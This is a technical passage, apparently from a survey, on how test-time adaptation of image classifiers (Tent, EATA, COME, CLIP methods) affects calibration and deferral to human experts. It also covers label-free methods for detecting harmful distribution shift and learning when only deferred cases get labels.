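Wang and colleagues tested Tent on datasets of photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. On ImageNet-C, the largest of these, the error rate was 49.9% with new values of μ and σ alone and 44.0% with the full method. At the most severe corruption level of CIFAR-10-C, the error rate fell from 40.8% without adaptation to 17.3% with new μ and σ alone and 14.3% with the full method, so updating μ and σ accounted for almost nine tenths of the gain. Tent made results worse on one hard shift, raising the error rate of a classifier trained on handwritten digits from 71.3% to 79.8% on house numbers in street photographs.

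Later methods are more accurate. In *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared several of them on the most severe level of ImageNet-C. These included their own EATA, which skips uncertain and repetitive images when it updates the model, and EATA-C, a variant designed to keep confidence realistic. The table shows accuracy and expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence.

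| Method | ResNet-50: accuracy | ResNet-50: calibration error | Vision transformer: accuracy | Vision transformer: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 17.9% | 12.6% | 39.8% | 7.5% |
| New μ and σ only | 33.7% | 2.7% | – | – |
| Tent | 43.1% | 8.5% | 53.9% | 8.8% |
| EATA | 48.4% | 14.3% | 62.6% | 14.6% |
| EATA-C | 49.5% | 5.7% | 66.7% | 5.1% |

The vision transformer normalizes each image separately, so it has no batch statistics to re-estimate. Tent restarted from the original weights for each kind of corruption because its errors otherwise build up, while EATA and EATA-C ran through all 15 kinds without a reset.

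For ResNet-50, re-estimating μ and σ nearly doubled accuracy and cut calibration error by more than three quarters. Also minimizing entropy added another nine points of accuracy but tripled the calibration error. EATA had a larger calibration error than the unadapted network.

Much recent work adapts vision-language models such as CLIP, which classify an image by comparing it with short text descriptions of the classes. In *The Illusion of Progress?*, Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 adaptation methods under the same conditions. On ten specialized datasets, one version of CLIP was right 55.8% of the time without adaptation. A 2022 method that tunes the text description to lower entropy reached 57.8%, and the best later method reached 59.4%. Average calibration error rose with every method they measured, from 5.7% to 32.2% with the most accurate one.

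Some newer methods improve accuracy more, with a similar loss of calibration. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that DLAE, a 2026 method, raised CLIP's average accuracy on four variants of ImageNet from 57.2% to 64.1%, but also raised its calibration error from 5.0% to 21.5%.

### Why a fixed threshold hands over too few cases

Minimizing entropy raises the model's confidence in both right and wrong answers. With two classes, let p be the probability of the class that the model favors and z the log-odds of that class. The slope of the entropy with respect to z is −z × p × (1 − p). This is negative whenever z is positive, so each step raises p. The push is strongest when p is about 0.82, not far below the deferral threshold of 0.90 in the earlier example, and fades as p approaches 0.5 or 1.

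Jiang and colleagues measured this effect on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, using only images for which CLIP's answer stayed the same after adaptation. Accuracy on these images cannot change, yet average confidence rose by 8.8 to 29.7 percentage points across the four methods compared, and calibration error rose by 8.6 to 20.3 points. The effect can also occur when conditions stay the same. In *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025), Tent's calibration error tripled over a run in which all the images had the same kind of noise.

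An operator can repair the damage only if the cases are still in the right order. The table shows six made-up cases before and after two possible updates, neither of which changes any answer. It uses the earlier expert, who is right on 95% of all cases, so the threshold is 0.90 and each deferred case costs 0.10 on average. Each case that the model keeps and gets wrong costs 1.

| Case | Model's answer | Confidence before | After sharpening | After reordering |
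|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 0.97 | 0.999 | 0.99 |
| B | Right | 0.92 | 0.992 | 0.95 |
| C | Right | 0.85 | 0.970 | 0.97 |
| D | Wrong | 0.80 | 0.941 | 0.98 |
| E | Right | 0.70 | 0.845 | 0.91 |
| F | Wrong | 0.60 | 0.692 | 0.92 |
| Total cost, threshold 0.90 | | 0.40 | 1.20 | 2.00 |
| Total cost, best threshold | | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Sharpening doubles every log-odds, so the system now keeps C and D as well as A and B, and it gets D wrong. But the order of the cases is unchanged, so doubling the log-odds of the threshold as well, which raises it from 0.90 to 0.988, restores the original decisions and their cost of 0.40.

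After reordering, D has higher confidence than three of the right answers. Any threshold that hands over D also hands over B, C, E and F, which costs at least 0.50. Handing over all six cases would cost 0.60, so the model's confidence is now of little use, whatever the threshold.

The usual measure of this ordering is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) interprets it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means that confidence carries no information about correctness. The six cases form eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Before the update and after sharpening, the right answer has the higher confidence in seven of the eight pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875. After reordering, it has the higher confidence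 in only four, and the AUROC falls to 0.5.

A new threshold fully corrects for sharpening only if the expert is equally accurate on every case. Otherwise the operator has to undo the sharpening itself, here by halving the log-odds of the model's probability.

The updates also affect fitted deferral rules. The small network that Jitkrittum and colleagues trained on a model's output probabilities would receive probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than those it was trained on. In Mozannar and Sontag's design, the same network produces the "defer" score and the class scores, so new values of γ and β change the "defer" score even though the expert hasn't changed. If the entropy includes "defer" as a class, the updates also push the probability of "defer" towards 0 or 1.

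### Evidence on ranking

*Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization* (Lee, Das and colleagues, 2023) ran Tent on CIFAR-10-C for 50 rounds, each with all 15 kinds of corruption, and never reset the model. Afterwards, the model's confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 58.29 out of 100. The AUROC was 89.42 when using the change in confidence instead, which is the adapted model's probability for the class the original model predicted, minus the original model's probability for that class.

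The change in confidence is informative because all cases share γ and β. Each case pushes these parameters toward more confidence in its own prediction, but most of the combined push comes from cases the model gets right, so wrong answers often lose confidence. Both AUROC figures describe the same heavily adapted model, so they compare two signals but do not show how much of the original ranking Tent destroyed. A deferral rule could use the change in confidence if the original model kept running alongside the adapted one. The change is not a probability of being right, so the operator would still need labeled cases to choose a threshold.

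*COME* (Zhang, Bian and colleagues, 2024) used a measure closer to deferral, the share of the model's right answers that a system flags when its threshold is set to flag 95% of the wrong ones. On the most severe level of ImageNet-C, adapting a vision transformer with Tent raised its accuracy from 39.8% to 52.8%, but the share of right answers flagged also rose, from 67.5% to 70.1%.

These averages allow a rough estimate of how much the extra accuracy helps a deferral system. Before adaptation, 60.2% of the model's answers are wrong. The system would hand over 95% of these and 67.5% of the right ones, or about 84% of all cases. After Tent, it would hand over about 82%. The 13-point gain in accuracy therefore lets the model keep only about two more cases in every hundred, although the error rate among the cases it keeps falls from about 19% to 13%. Even this improvement requires a threshold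 chosen with labels from the new population. With the old threshold, the model's sharper confidence after Tent could let many more errors through.

According to *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020), AUROC values for detecting errors are not directly comparable between models, because each model makes its own errors. The same problem arises when comparing a model before and after an update. An update might correct the model's low-confidence errors and leave only those that were hard to detect. The AUROC would then fall even though the model made fewer mistakes.

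The objection does not apply to images of unknown classes, because the set of unknown images is the same for every model. Sheng and colleagues removed half of the classes from CLIP's list of options and checked how well confidence separated images of the remaining classes from images of the removed ones. The average AUROC was 66.2 without adaptation and between 62.1 and 65.6 with seven methods that adapt to one image at a time. Adaptation therefore worsens the ranking somewhat, at least for these models, but it harms calibration much more.

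A fairer test of deferral fixes the share of cases that the model keeps and compares error rates on those cases. *ShiftGuard* (2026), an evaluation of confidence scores for image classifiers, reports this error rate with 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% of cases kept. Published work on test-time adaptation mostly reports only accuracy and calibration error. As of December 2026, no study appears to have measured the total cost of a deferral rule with an expert before and after adaptation on unlabeled cases, so it is unknown what share of the lost performance adaptation recovers.

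### Repairing confidence after an update

One way to choose a new threshold is to keep a set of labeled cases from the old population and refit the threshold on them after each update. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) do this in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* to monitor an adapted model, refitting the level of uncertainty above which a case counts as a likely error. A deferral rule could use the same step. It works to the extent that an update raises confidence equally on old and new images. If the model is more overconfident on the new images, a rule using the refitted threshold will still defer too few cases.

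Jiang and colleagues correct the confidence of each prediction without labels. They run the original model on the same image and compare the entropy of its prediction with that of the adapted model. If adaptation has lowered the entropy, they divide the adapted class scores by the smallest number that restores the original level, which never changes the model's answer. Average calibration error was between 7.5% and 28.5% before the correction, depending on the method and datasets, and between 3.8% and 8.2% after it.

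With two classes, entropy determines the top probability. If adaptation moved a prediction from 70% to 85%, the repair therefore returns it to 70%, and a system with a fixed threshold defers every case it would have deferred before adaptation. This is cautious, but it prevents the model from taking over cases on which it has actually improved. The repair worsened calibration on Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects on which the original CLIP was underconfident. One adaptation method had lowered the calibration error there from 5.1% to 1.7%, and the repair raised it to 5.4%.

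A single correction for all cases is not enough when conditions keep changing. Nam and colleagues ran a fixed model through a series of corruptions. Its calibration error was about 20% on both the first and the last 1,000 images, but the pattern of errors across confidence levels was very different. They therefore estimate confidence separately for each image. Their method repeatedly makes small changes to the mean and spread of the image's early features, which mostly reflect style rather than content, and counts how often the prediction stays the same. It lowers the resulting confidence if the model shows signs of collapse. Calibration error was 13 percentage points lower on average than with conventional methods. Unlike a new threshold, this approach can change the order of the cases, so it could in principle also repair a damaged ranking.

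### Changing what the model learns from

Another option is to make the updates themselves less harmful. EATA skips images whose predictions have entropy above a set limit, because Tan and colleagues found that learning from very uncertain images can lower accuracy. It also skips images whose predictions are close to the average prediction for the images it has already learned from. In the ResNet-50 test above, it learned from about 29,700 of every 50,000 images. A penalty keeps the parameters that matter most for the original kind of image close to their old values, which is useful in a hospital that runs an old scanner next to a new one.

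Filtering does not prevent overconfidence, as EATA's calibration error shows. Confident mistakes pass the filter, and updates to the shared parameters also make the model more confident on the images that the filter excluded. Zhang and colleagues tried various entropy limits with Tent and found that the model still became overconfident and lost accuracy after a brief improvement.

EATA-C changes the objective as well. For each selected image, it compares the full network with a version that skips some layers at random. The update lowers the entropy of the prediction if both predict the same class and raises it if they disagree. Another term brings the smaller network's prediction closer to the full network's, which rewards consistency instead of confidence. EATA-C had the best accuracy in the comparison above and less than half of EATA's calibration error.

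Zhang and colleagues' method, COME, lets the model lower its entropy without committing to a class. Given a score s for each of K classes, it reserves a share u = K / Σ exp(s) for uncertainty. With two classes and scores of 2 and 0, u is 2/8.39, or 24%, and the first class gets the other 76%. The usual softmax formula would give that class 88%. COME then minimizes the entropy of all the shares, including u. It also prevents the updates from lowering entropy by making all scores larger.

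Replacing Tent's objective with COME raised accuracy in the vision transformer test from 52.8% to 61.2%. Flagging 95% of the wrong answers now meant also flagging 66.5% of the right ones, down from 70.1% with Tent and slightly below the level before adaptation. By the same rough arithmetic as before, a deferral system would hand over about 78% of cases, compared with 82% after Tent. Most of the gain in average accuracy came from limiting the size of the scores. The "uncertain" share helped mainly on the worst corruption, where it raised accuracy from 25.5% to 51.7%.

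An operator who has labels can check each update before using it. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models that choose among fixed options. It keeps an update only if it significantly improves accuracy on held-out new cases and lowers accuracy on older ones by at most five points, and otherwise rolls it back. It then sets a separate abstention threshold for each new kind of data. On a small model, this gave higher accuracy than all the standard methods tested, but on a larger one it was 0.4 to 1.4 points behind them because the check rejected useful updates. The procedure needs a labeled batch for every new set of conditions, a requirement that most of the methods in this section were designed to avoid.

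### Collapse and other failures

An adapted model can collapse, meaning it assigns nearly every case to one class with very high confidence. This is especially harmful for deferral because a rule based on confidence then defers almost no cases, so the expert no longer sees the ones that would reveal the problem.

Long runs make collapse more likely. In Lee and colleagues' test, the unadapted model had an error rate of 18.3%. Tent lowered it to 12.6% in the first round, but it had risen to 45.8% by the fiftieth. When the stream also contained images of unknown classes, the error rate was 27.8% in the first round and 85.2% in the last.

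Resetting the model to its original weights after every round would have kept the error rate at 12.6% in the first of these tests, because every round used the same images. Resetting would not have been enough with unknown classes in the stream, because a single round already did more harm than good. Lee and colleagues instead learn only from cases in which confidence in the original answer has not fallen. After 50 rounds, this held the error rate at 14.1% without unknown classes and 15.8% with them. Re-estimating μ and σ alone did about as well, at 14.5% and 15.7%. These statistics are computed separately for each batch, so mistakes cannot accumulate. An operator who mainly wants reliable deferral could reasonably start with re-estimation and add entropy minimization only if labeled tests show a benefit.

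Methods designed for stability can also fail. SAR filters out uncertain images and looks for parameter values at which small changes have little effect. In one of Zhang and colleagues' long runs, its accuracy fell from 52.0% at the start to 0.1% by the tenth corruption. Tan and colleagues tested SAR on another vision transformer through 15 corruptions, and it averaged 58.2% accuracy without collapsing. A successful test on one network is therefore weak evidence that the method will be stable on another.

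**Small batches.** The error in an estimated mean is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size. The standard error of μ is one eighth of the feature's standard deviation with 64 images, but half with four. A clinic that handles a few cases an hour must either wait for a larger batch or accept noisy predictions. Some methods avoid this problem by adapting to one image at a time, using altered copies of it. One of them, MEMO, needed 64 learning steps per image in Tan and colleagues' ResNet-50 test and reached 23.1% accuracy with a calibration error of 19.5%. Re-estimating the statistics from batches gave higher accuracy and lower calibration error.

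**Skewed class mixes.** Normalization adjusts for a new mix of patients in the same way as for a new scanner. Suppose a feature averages 2 in positive cases and 0 in negative ones, and half of the training cases were positive, so μ was 1. In a batch with 10% positives, μ is 0.2. Leaving aside the change in σ, a typical negative case is now 0.2 below the mean instead of 1, so it looks more like a positive one even though the images of each class haven't changed. The model's error rates for each class also change, so the label-shift estimators described earlier would need a newly measured confusion matrix.

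A common safeguard against collapse can make this worse. Some methods, including SHOT, reward the model for spreading its predictions over the classes within a batch, according to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026). In a screening program where 99% of women are healthy, an even spread is wrong, so the reward pushes the model towards false alarms.

Schirmer and colleagues built an alarm for such failures that needs no labels from the new cases. It tracks the share of cases that exceed the refitted uncertainty threshold and subtracts the share that would be false positives on the old data. This gives a lower bound on the error rate, and the alarm goes off once the bound is clearly above the original error rate plus a tolerance. In their experiments, the alarm reliably detected harmful drops in performance across a range of shifts and adaptation methods. It can still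 miss errors the model makes with high confidence, because those cases stay below the uncertainty threshold.

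## What unlabeled cases cannot reveal

Each method described so far assumes something about what has changed. Re-estimating class proportions assumes that each class still looks the same, and minimizing entropy assumes that confident predictions are mostly right. Unlabeled cases cannot confirm either assumption, because a change that ruins the model's accuracy can produce the same images and scores as a harmless one.

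### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose a hospital starts to receive a new kind of image. The radiologist is right on 80% of these images. The model is right on 90% of them in one scenario and 60% in another. The images and the model's scores are the same in both scenarios, and nothing about a single image shows whether the model is right about it. Any rule that uses only this information must therefore behave the same way in both scenarios, and the only thing left to set is the share d of cases to defer.

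The oracle rule keeps every case in the first world and defers every case in the second. Compared with the oracle, deferring a share d of the cases adds 0.10 × d errors per case in the first world and 0.20 × (1 − d) in the second.

| Share deferred | Extra errors if the model is right 90% of the time | Extra errors if it is right 60% of the time | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
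| 1/2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2/3 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

The worst loss is smallest when the losses in the two worlds are equal, at d = 2/3. This rule still loses about 0.067 per case against the oracle, and a million more unlabeled images would not reduce that. An operator who wants to limit the error rate instead of the gap to the oracle should defer everything. The error rate is then 20% in both worlds, whereas deferring two thirds of the cases gives 26.7% in the second.

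Comparing the model's answers with the radiologist's does not always help. In the first world, the two agree on 74% of cases if their errors are independent and there are only two classes. In the second world, the model is much worse, but the two can still agree on 74% of cases if they are both right on 57% and both wrong on 17%.

The operator could probably tell which world they are in by labeling 20 randomly chosen cases. The model should get about 18 right in the first world and 12 in the second. If the operator concludes that the model is good only if it gets at least 16 right, the chance of a wrong conclusion is about 5% in either world.

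### Applying the wrong correction

An update method avoids this limit by assuming that one of the two worlds is impossible. If the assumption is wrong, the update can do more harm than leaving the rule unchanged.

In the earlier example, the model scores a case at 7%, and the expert is right on 95% of positives and 75% of negatives. Positives again rise from 10% to 30%, but now through covariate shift alone. For example, a clinic may start to see older patients, whose images more often look suspicious, while any given image is as likely to be positive as before. The case therefore still has a 7% chance of being positive. If the operator learns the 30% figure from a health authority and assumes label shift, the prior correction raises the case's score to 22.5%. The expert then appears slightly more likely to be right than the model, so the system defers. On this case, the expert's true error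 rate is 23.6%, compared with 7% for the model.

The mistake adds 16.6 percentage points of error on this case. If the change really were label shift, deferring the same case would reduce error by only 2 points. The mistake also increases error on other cases. The best rule under covariate shift defers cases with raw scores from 0.21 to 0.94, but the mistaken correction defers those from 0.064 to 0.80. Cases scored between 0.064 and 0.21 therefore go to an expert who is up to 17 points less accurate on them than the model. The model keeps cases scored between 0.80 and 0.94, on which the expert would be up to 11 points more accurate.

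Leaving the policy unchanged is also risky. Under true label shift, the static rule lost 34 points on a case with a raw score of 0.20.

Sometimes the unlabeled data fit both label shift and covariate shift exactly. Suppose the earlier screening model, which flags 70% of positives and 5% of negatives, flags 24.5% of the new cases. Under label shift, those two rates stay the same, so 30% of the new cases are positive. Under covariate shift, the share of positives stays at 61% among flagged cases and 3.4% among unflagged ones, so only 17.5% of the new cases are positive.

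If a model outputs many different scores, the operator can partly check for label shift. Under label shift, the distribution of new scores must be a mixture of the old distributions for positives and negatives, so if no mixture fits, the operator can rule out label shift. A good fit does not confirm label shift, because covariate shift can change the mix of inputs in any way, including one that produces the same scores.

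### Abstaining on unfamiliar cases

If the operator cannot tell whether the model still works on unfamiliar cases, the system can hand those cases over. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into an algorithm called Rejectron, which guarantees few errors on new cases from any source. The basic guarantee assumes that each input has one correct answer that never changes, and that some rule in the model's class (for instance, some linear classifier) always gives it. The algorithm needs labeled old cases and a batch of unlabeled new ones.

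1. Train a classifier h on the old cases.
2. Among the classifiers of the same class that agree with h on every old case, find the one that disagrees with h on the most new cases.
3. Reject every input on which the two disagree. In a deferral system, these cases would go to the expert.
4. Repeat with the remaining new cases until no such classifier disagrees with h on more than a small share ε of the batch.

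The correct rule agrees with h on all the old cases, so it is one of the candidates in step 2. If h were still wrong on more than a share ε of the batch, the correct rule would disagree with it there and the search would continue, so h is wrong on at most a share ε when the search stops. Each round rejects more than ε of the batch, so the search takes fewer than 1/ε rounds. The algorithm never rejects an old case, so it rarely rejects other cases from the old population.

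With n old and n new cases, Goldwasser and colleagues set ε to

ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the system then accepts and misclassifies at most a fraction 2ε* of future new cases, and rejects at most a fraction ε* of cases from the old population. The VC dimension, d, is the largest number of cases that the class of classifiers can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers with nine inputs, d is 10. With 100,000 cases of each kind and δ = 5%, ε* is about 0.10, so the guarantee allows errors on up to 20% of new cases. With ten million cases of each kind, it allows errors on up to about 2.3%. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no method can do much better in the worst case, because the sum of errors and rejections cannot shrink faster than √(d/n).

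The guarantee limits rejections, the cases sent to the expert, to a share ε* only in the old population. In the new one, the limit is ε* plus the total variation distance between the two populations, which is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they do not overlap. If a new scanner makes every image unlike any earlier one, the system may send everything to the expert. The limit is lower when familiar images merely become more common. Rejected images that are at most twice as common as before make up at most 2ε* of all new cases.

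The guarantee also does not cover the expert's accuracy. Rejectron limits the model's errors, but if the expert does worse than the model on the rejected cases, deferring them increases the total loss.

Ambiguous cases weaken the guarantee further. Suppose the best rule in the class errs on a share η of both old and new cases. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that no method can guarantee that the error rate on new cases and the rejection rate on old ones will both be below √(η/8). With η = 2%, that limit is 5%. The limit applies to screening because many radiology images are ambiguous even to the best reader.

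Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version on handwritten letters. They trained the classifier on eight lowercase letters and tested it on a mix of lowercase and capital letters. A second classifier learned to tell old images from new ones, and the system rejected images that looked clearly new. With a suitable threshold, the system made few errors on the new mix and rejected few old images. SelectiveNet, a network that uses only old data to learn when to abstain, also did well, with an error rate of 0.8%, but it rejected 46% of the mix.

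In a second test, half of the images were near-copies of a few that the classifier had misclassified. SelectiveNet failed on these because it does not use the new batch and so cannot detect that the same mistake recurs. The simplified Rejectron handled them well.

*Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) describes a method that is easier to build from ordinary classifiers. It separates cases by the model's positive and negative predictions, then trains further classifiers within each group to recognize and reject new cases that are clearly unlike the old ones. Guarantees of this kind are impossible without both unlabeled new cases and the option to abstain.

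A simpler policy is to keep using the model's confidence and recalibrate it. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares such systems with an oracle that accepts cases in exact order of correctness. It splits the gap between them into several parts, including one for badly ordered cases and one that covers shift. Calibration methods that only rescale confidence rarely change the order, so they do little to close the gap. Rejectron can change which cases go to the expert because it uses information from the new batch.

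### Detecting a harmful change

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) turns Rejectron's search into an alarm called Detectron. Detectron trains up to five classifiers to agree with the deployed model on the old data and disagree with it on a small batch of new cases. Of the new cases, each classifier trains only on those where all earlier classifiers agreed with the deployed model. Agreement on the old data takes priority because the training objective gives less weight to disagreeing on the whole new batch than to classifying one more old case correctly.

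The procedure is then repeated 100 times with held-out batches of old cases. If the classifiers' disagreement is higher on the new batch than on 95% of the old ones, the test raises an alarm. The reasoning is that the old data don't determine the correct answers for such a batch, so the model's accuracy on it is in doubt.

A variant measures how uncertain the combined predictions are instead of counting disputes. The table compares how often it detected a real shift, at a false alarm rate of 5%, with the best result from seven other methods.

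| Data | Method | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, newly collected photographs | Detectron | 35% | 56% | 92% |
| | Best other method | 33% | 52% | 74% |
| Camelyon17, tissue slides from other hospitals | Detectron | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| | Best other method | 42% | 62% | 89% |
| Heart disease records from other health systems | Detectron | 45% | 88% | 100% |
| | Best other method | 15% | 51% | 98% |

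The model's accuracy had fallen substantially on all three new datasets, so these were harmful shifts. In the CIFAR test, the model was more accurate on the cases where no classifier disagreed with it, which suggests that a deferral system could send the other cases to the expert. But Detectron assumes covariate shift, so it offers no protection if the correct answers change while the images stay the same. It can also miss harmful shifts if the model class is too simple, because the extra classifiers then have little freedom to disagree with the model.

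Detectron tests one batch at a time. An operator who ran it on a separate batch every day with a 5% false alarm rate would have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days. Sequential methods avoid this by setting the false alarm rate for the whole stream.

**Label shift.** Evans and G'Sell (2021), in *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift*, built a sequential test for changes in class proportions. They used records of 5,720 children and teenagers with fever in three Vietnamese hospitals, 30% of whom had dengue. An outbreak that multiplied dengue cases by five would raise this share to about 68%. If the classifier gives a patient a probability p of dengue, the test calculates

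λ = (0.68/0.30) × p + (0.32/0.70) × (1 − p).

A patient at 80% gives 1.90 and a patient at 10% gives 0.64. The test multiplies these values together as patients arrive, restarts from 1 whenever the product falls below 1, and raises the alarm when the product passes a set level.

With one false alarm per 500 patients on average, the test detected a simulated outbreak after about 26 patients. A version that used the true diagnoses detected it after about 12. The test worked equally well without the exact size of the outbreak, by averaging over final shares from 60% to 80%.

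The test is much slower to raise an alarm when its assumption fails. In a simulation, positives rose from 40% to 70% of cases, and in some runs the typical inputs of each class changed too. The table shows the average number of cases before an alarm for this test and for a general test for any change in the model's scores. Both tests again averaged one false alarm per 500 cases.

| What changed besides the proportions | Label-shift test | General test |
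|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29 | 35 |
| The classes moved closer together | 70 | 64 |
| The classes became identical | 184 | 92 |
| The classes swapped sides | 541 | 177 |

The label-shift test is slowest when the model has become useless or worse. In the last row, it takes longer than the average time between false alarms. The general test is the better choice for an operator who isn't sure the change is label shift, because it is only slightly slower when the change is label shift.

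**Rising error rates.** Neither of these sequential tests shows whether the model is making more mistakes. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a second model that estimates the first model's error on each case. The estimates can be rough, as long as they mostly rank large errors above small ones. The method then counts the cases with a high estimated error. The alarm for adapted models in the previous section builds on this method and works similarly, but counts cases with high uncertainty instead.

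The method detected 83% of the harmful artificial shifts in four datasets, and 11% of its alarms were false. Simply averaging the estimated errors detected 67%, with 41% false alarms. Natural shifts were harder to detect. Amoukou and colleagues trained income classifiers on 2014 census data from individual US states and tested them on other states and years. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, on average about 430 cases after they began, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. Because it missed more than half of these harmful shifts, the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the model still works.

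The limit on false alarms also assumes that cases with a high estimated error but a correct answer do not become more common, which can't be checked without labels. Any alarm based on images and scores goes off equally often in the two worlds at the start of this section, so one with a 5% false alarm rate in the first world detects the problem in the second only 5% of the time.

### Safeguards for automatic updates

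An operator who cannot verify an update can still limit the damage it does. Limiting the damage is especially important because whoever supplies the incoming cases can influence an update that learns from them.

**Limits on step size.** Schirmer and colleagues made Tent collapse by raising its learning rate, which sets the step size of each update, to 0.1. After a few updates, the model assigned every image to one class, even though the images had only mild noise. With a suitable learning rate, its predictions stayed varied.

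Small steps can add up, as they did in the earlier long test, where Tent's error rate climbed over 50 rounds. It therefore makes sense to also limit the total distance from the original parameters. EATA does this softly by penalizing changes to important parameters. For threshold updates, an operator could cap how far the estimated class proportions may move in a week, but this suggestion rests only on an analogy with the results on learning rates.

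Running a frozen copy of the original system alongside the updated one lets the operator limit how much an update can change the error rate, however the data have shifted. If the two versions would treat 3% of cases differently, either by giving another answer or by sending the case elsewhere, their error rates can differ by at most 3 percentage points. The operator can compute this share without labels and block any update that exceeds a chosen limit. But the limit also caps how much an update can help, so a strict one would block most of the large gains that adaptation can bring after a severe shift.

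The comparison does not show which version is better. To find out, the operator need only check the cases that the two versions handle differently, since the loss on the rest is the same under both. In the experiments described earlier, a frozen copy also supplied a better signal of which answers were wrong and a reference level for correcting overconfidence.

**Returning to the last good version.** In the language-model experiment described earlier, undoing every update that failed a check on labeled cases helped a small model but not a larger one.

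Without labels, it is hard to know which version was the last good one. If an alarm comes 430 cases late, the versions saved in the meantime may already be damaged, so the operator should keep older ones too. Saving the model, its thresholds and the estimated class proportions together is also sensible, because an old threshold may not suit new probabilities.

Restoring the old version helps only if the update caused the problem. If the cases have changed, the old version may do just as badly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) treats an alarm as a sign that the operator may need to stop the system and retrain the model.

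The advice to defer more cases after an alarm follows from comparing the errors caused by deferring when the model is still good with those caused by relying on it when it is not. In the two-worlds example, deferring every case adds 0.10 errors per case if the model is still good and avoids 0.20 if it is not, so it reduces expected errors once the chance of a bad model exceeds one third.

Suppose 10% of shifts are harmful, and an alarm goes off for 48% of the harmful shifts and 5% of the harmless ones. If it goes off, the chance that the shift is harmful rises to about 52%, which justifies deferring every case. If it doesn't go off, the chance falls only to about 6%.

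The calculation assumes that the expert stays 80% accurate with a much larger workload. If the extra cases lower that accuracy to 70%, deferring everything is better only when the chance of a bad model exceeds two thirds, so a 52% chance after an alarm is no longer enough.

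## Learning when only deferred cases are labeled (from 2021)

In the two-worlds example, 20 labels were enough to tell a good model from a bad one. A deferral system gets some labels without extra effort, because the expert's answer on a deferred case also shows whether the model would have been right. But the cases the model keeps get no labels, and those are the decisions that most need checking. A system that learns only from its deferrals can therefore settle on a bad rule and never get the labels that would reveal the mistake. The calculations below treat the expert as always right; a fallible expert would make the labels less reliable.

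### How a lucky start becomes permanent

Suppose a review has a loss of 0.25 and an error has a loss of 1. The system should then defer cases on which the model is right less than 75% of the time. At one confidence level, the model's true accuracy is 60%, but its answers on the first four reviewed cases are all correct, which has a probability of 0.6⁴, or about 0.13. A system that relies on the observed accuracy of 100% then stops deferring these cases. It gets no more labels at this level, so the observed accuracy stays at 100%. The expected loss per case is now 0.40 instead of 0.25, which adds 1,500 over 10,000 cases.

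The risk continues after the fourth review. If the system recalculates the average after every further review and keeps these cases as soon as the average exceeds 75%, it has about a 43% chance of ever falling into the trap.

The opposite mistake, underestimating the model, corrects itself. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time at another level, but gets two of the first four reviewed cases wrong. The system then defers these cases, with an expected loss of 0.25 on each instead of 0.10. But every deferral adds a label, so the model's measured accuracy climbs towards 90% and the system eventually stops deferring them.

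Drift can cause the same problem even without bad luck. If accuracy at a level falls from 90% to 60% after the system stops deferring that level's cases, the system gets no new labels from which to detect the drop.

Refitting the model on the available labels doesn't help either. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small example in which labels arrive only for accepted cases, as with loans. Any model with a positive weight accepts only applicants whose single feature equals 1, and all of them turn out well, so the data contain only successes however often the lender refits the model.

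### Apple tasting

Computer scientists have studied this kind of feedback since *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) described a learner that finds out the right answer only when it accepts an item. In the apple example, the learner either tastes or discards each apple. Tasting a bad apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but only tasting shows whether the apple was good. Reviewing a case in a deferral system is like tasting an apple, except that every review takes time or money, whereas tasting a good apple has no penalty.

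The standard solution is to taste some apples at random. Take a learner that, with full labels, would taste at most M₊ bad apples and discard at most M₋ good ones. According to Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, a conversion by Helmbold and colleagues limits its expected mistakes over T apples to

M₊ + 2√(T × M₋).

The second term reflects a tradeoff between two kinds of mistakes. Tasting a share p of the apples that the learner would otherwise discard adds at most pT mistakes. The learner discovers each wrong discard after about 1/p repetitions, which adds M₋/p mistakes. The total is smallest when p = √(M₋/T). With 10,000 apples, M₊ = 10 and M₋ = 4, the learner should taste 2% of the apples it would otherwise discard, and the bound is 410 mistakes, compared with 14 under full labels.

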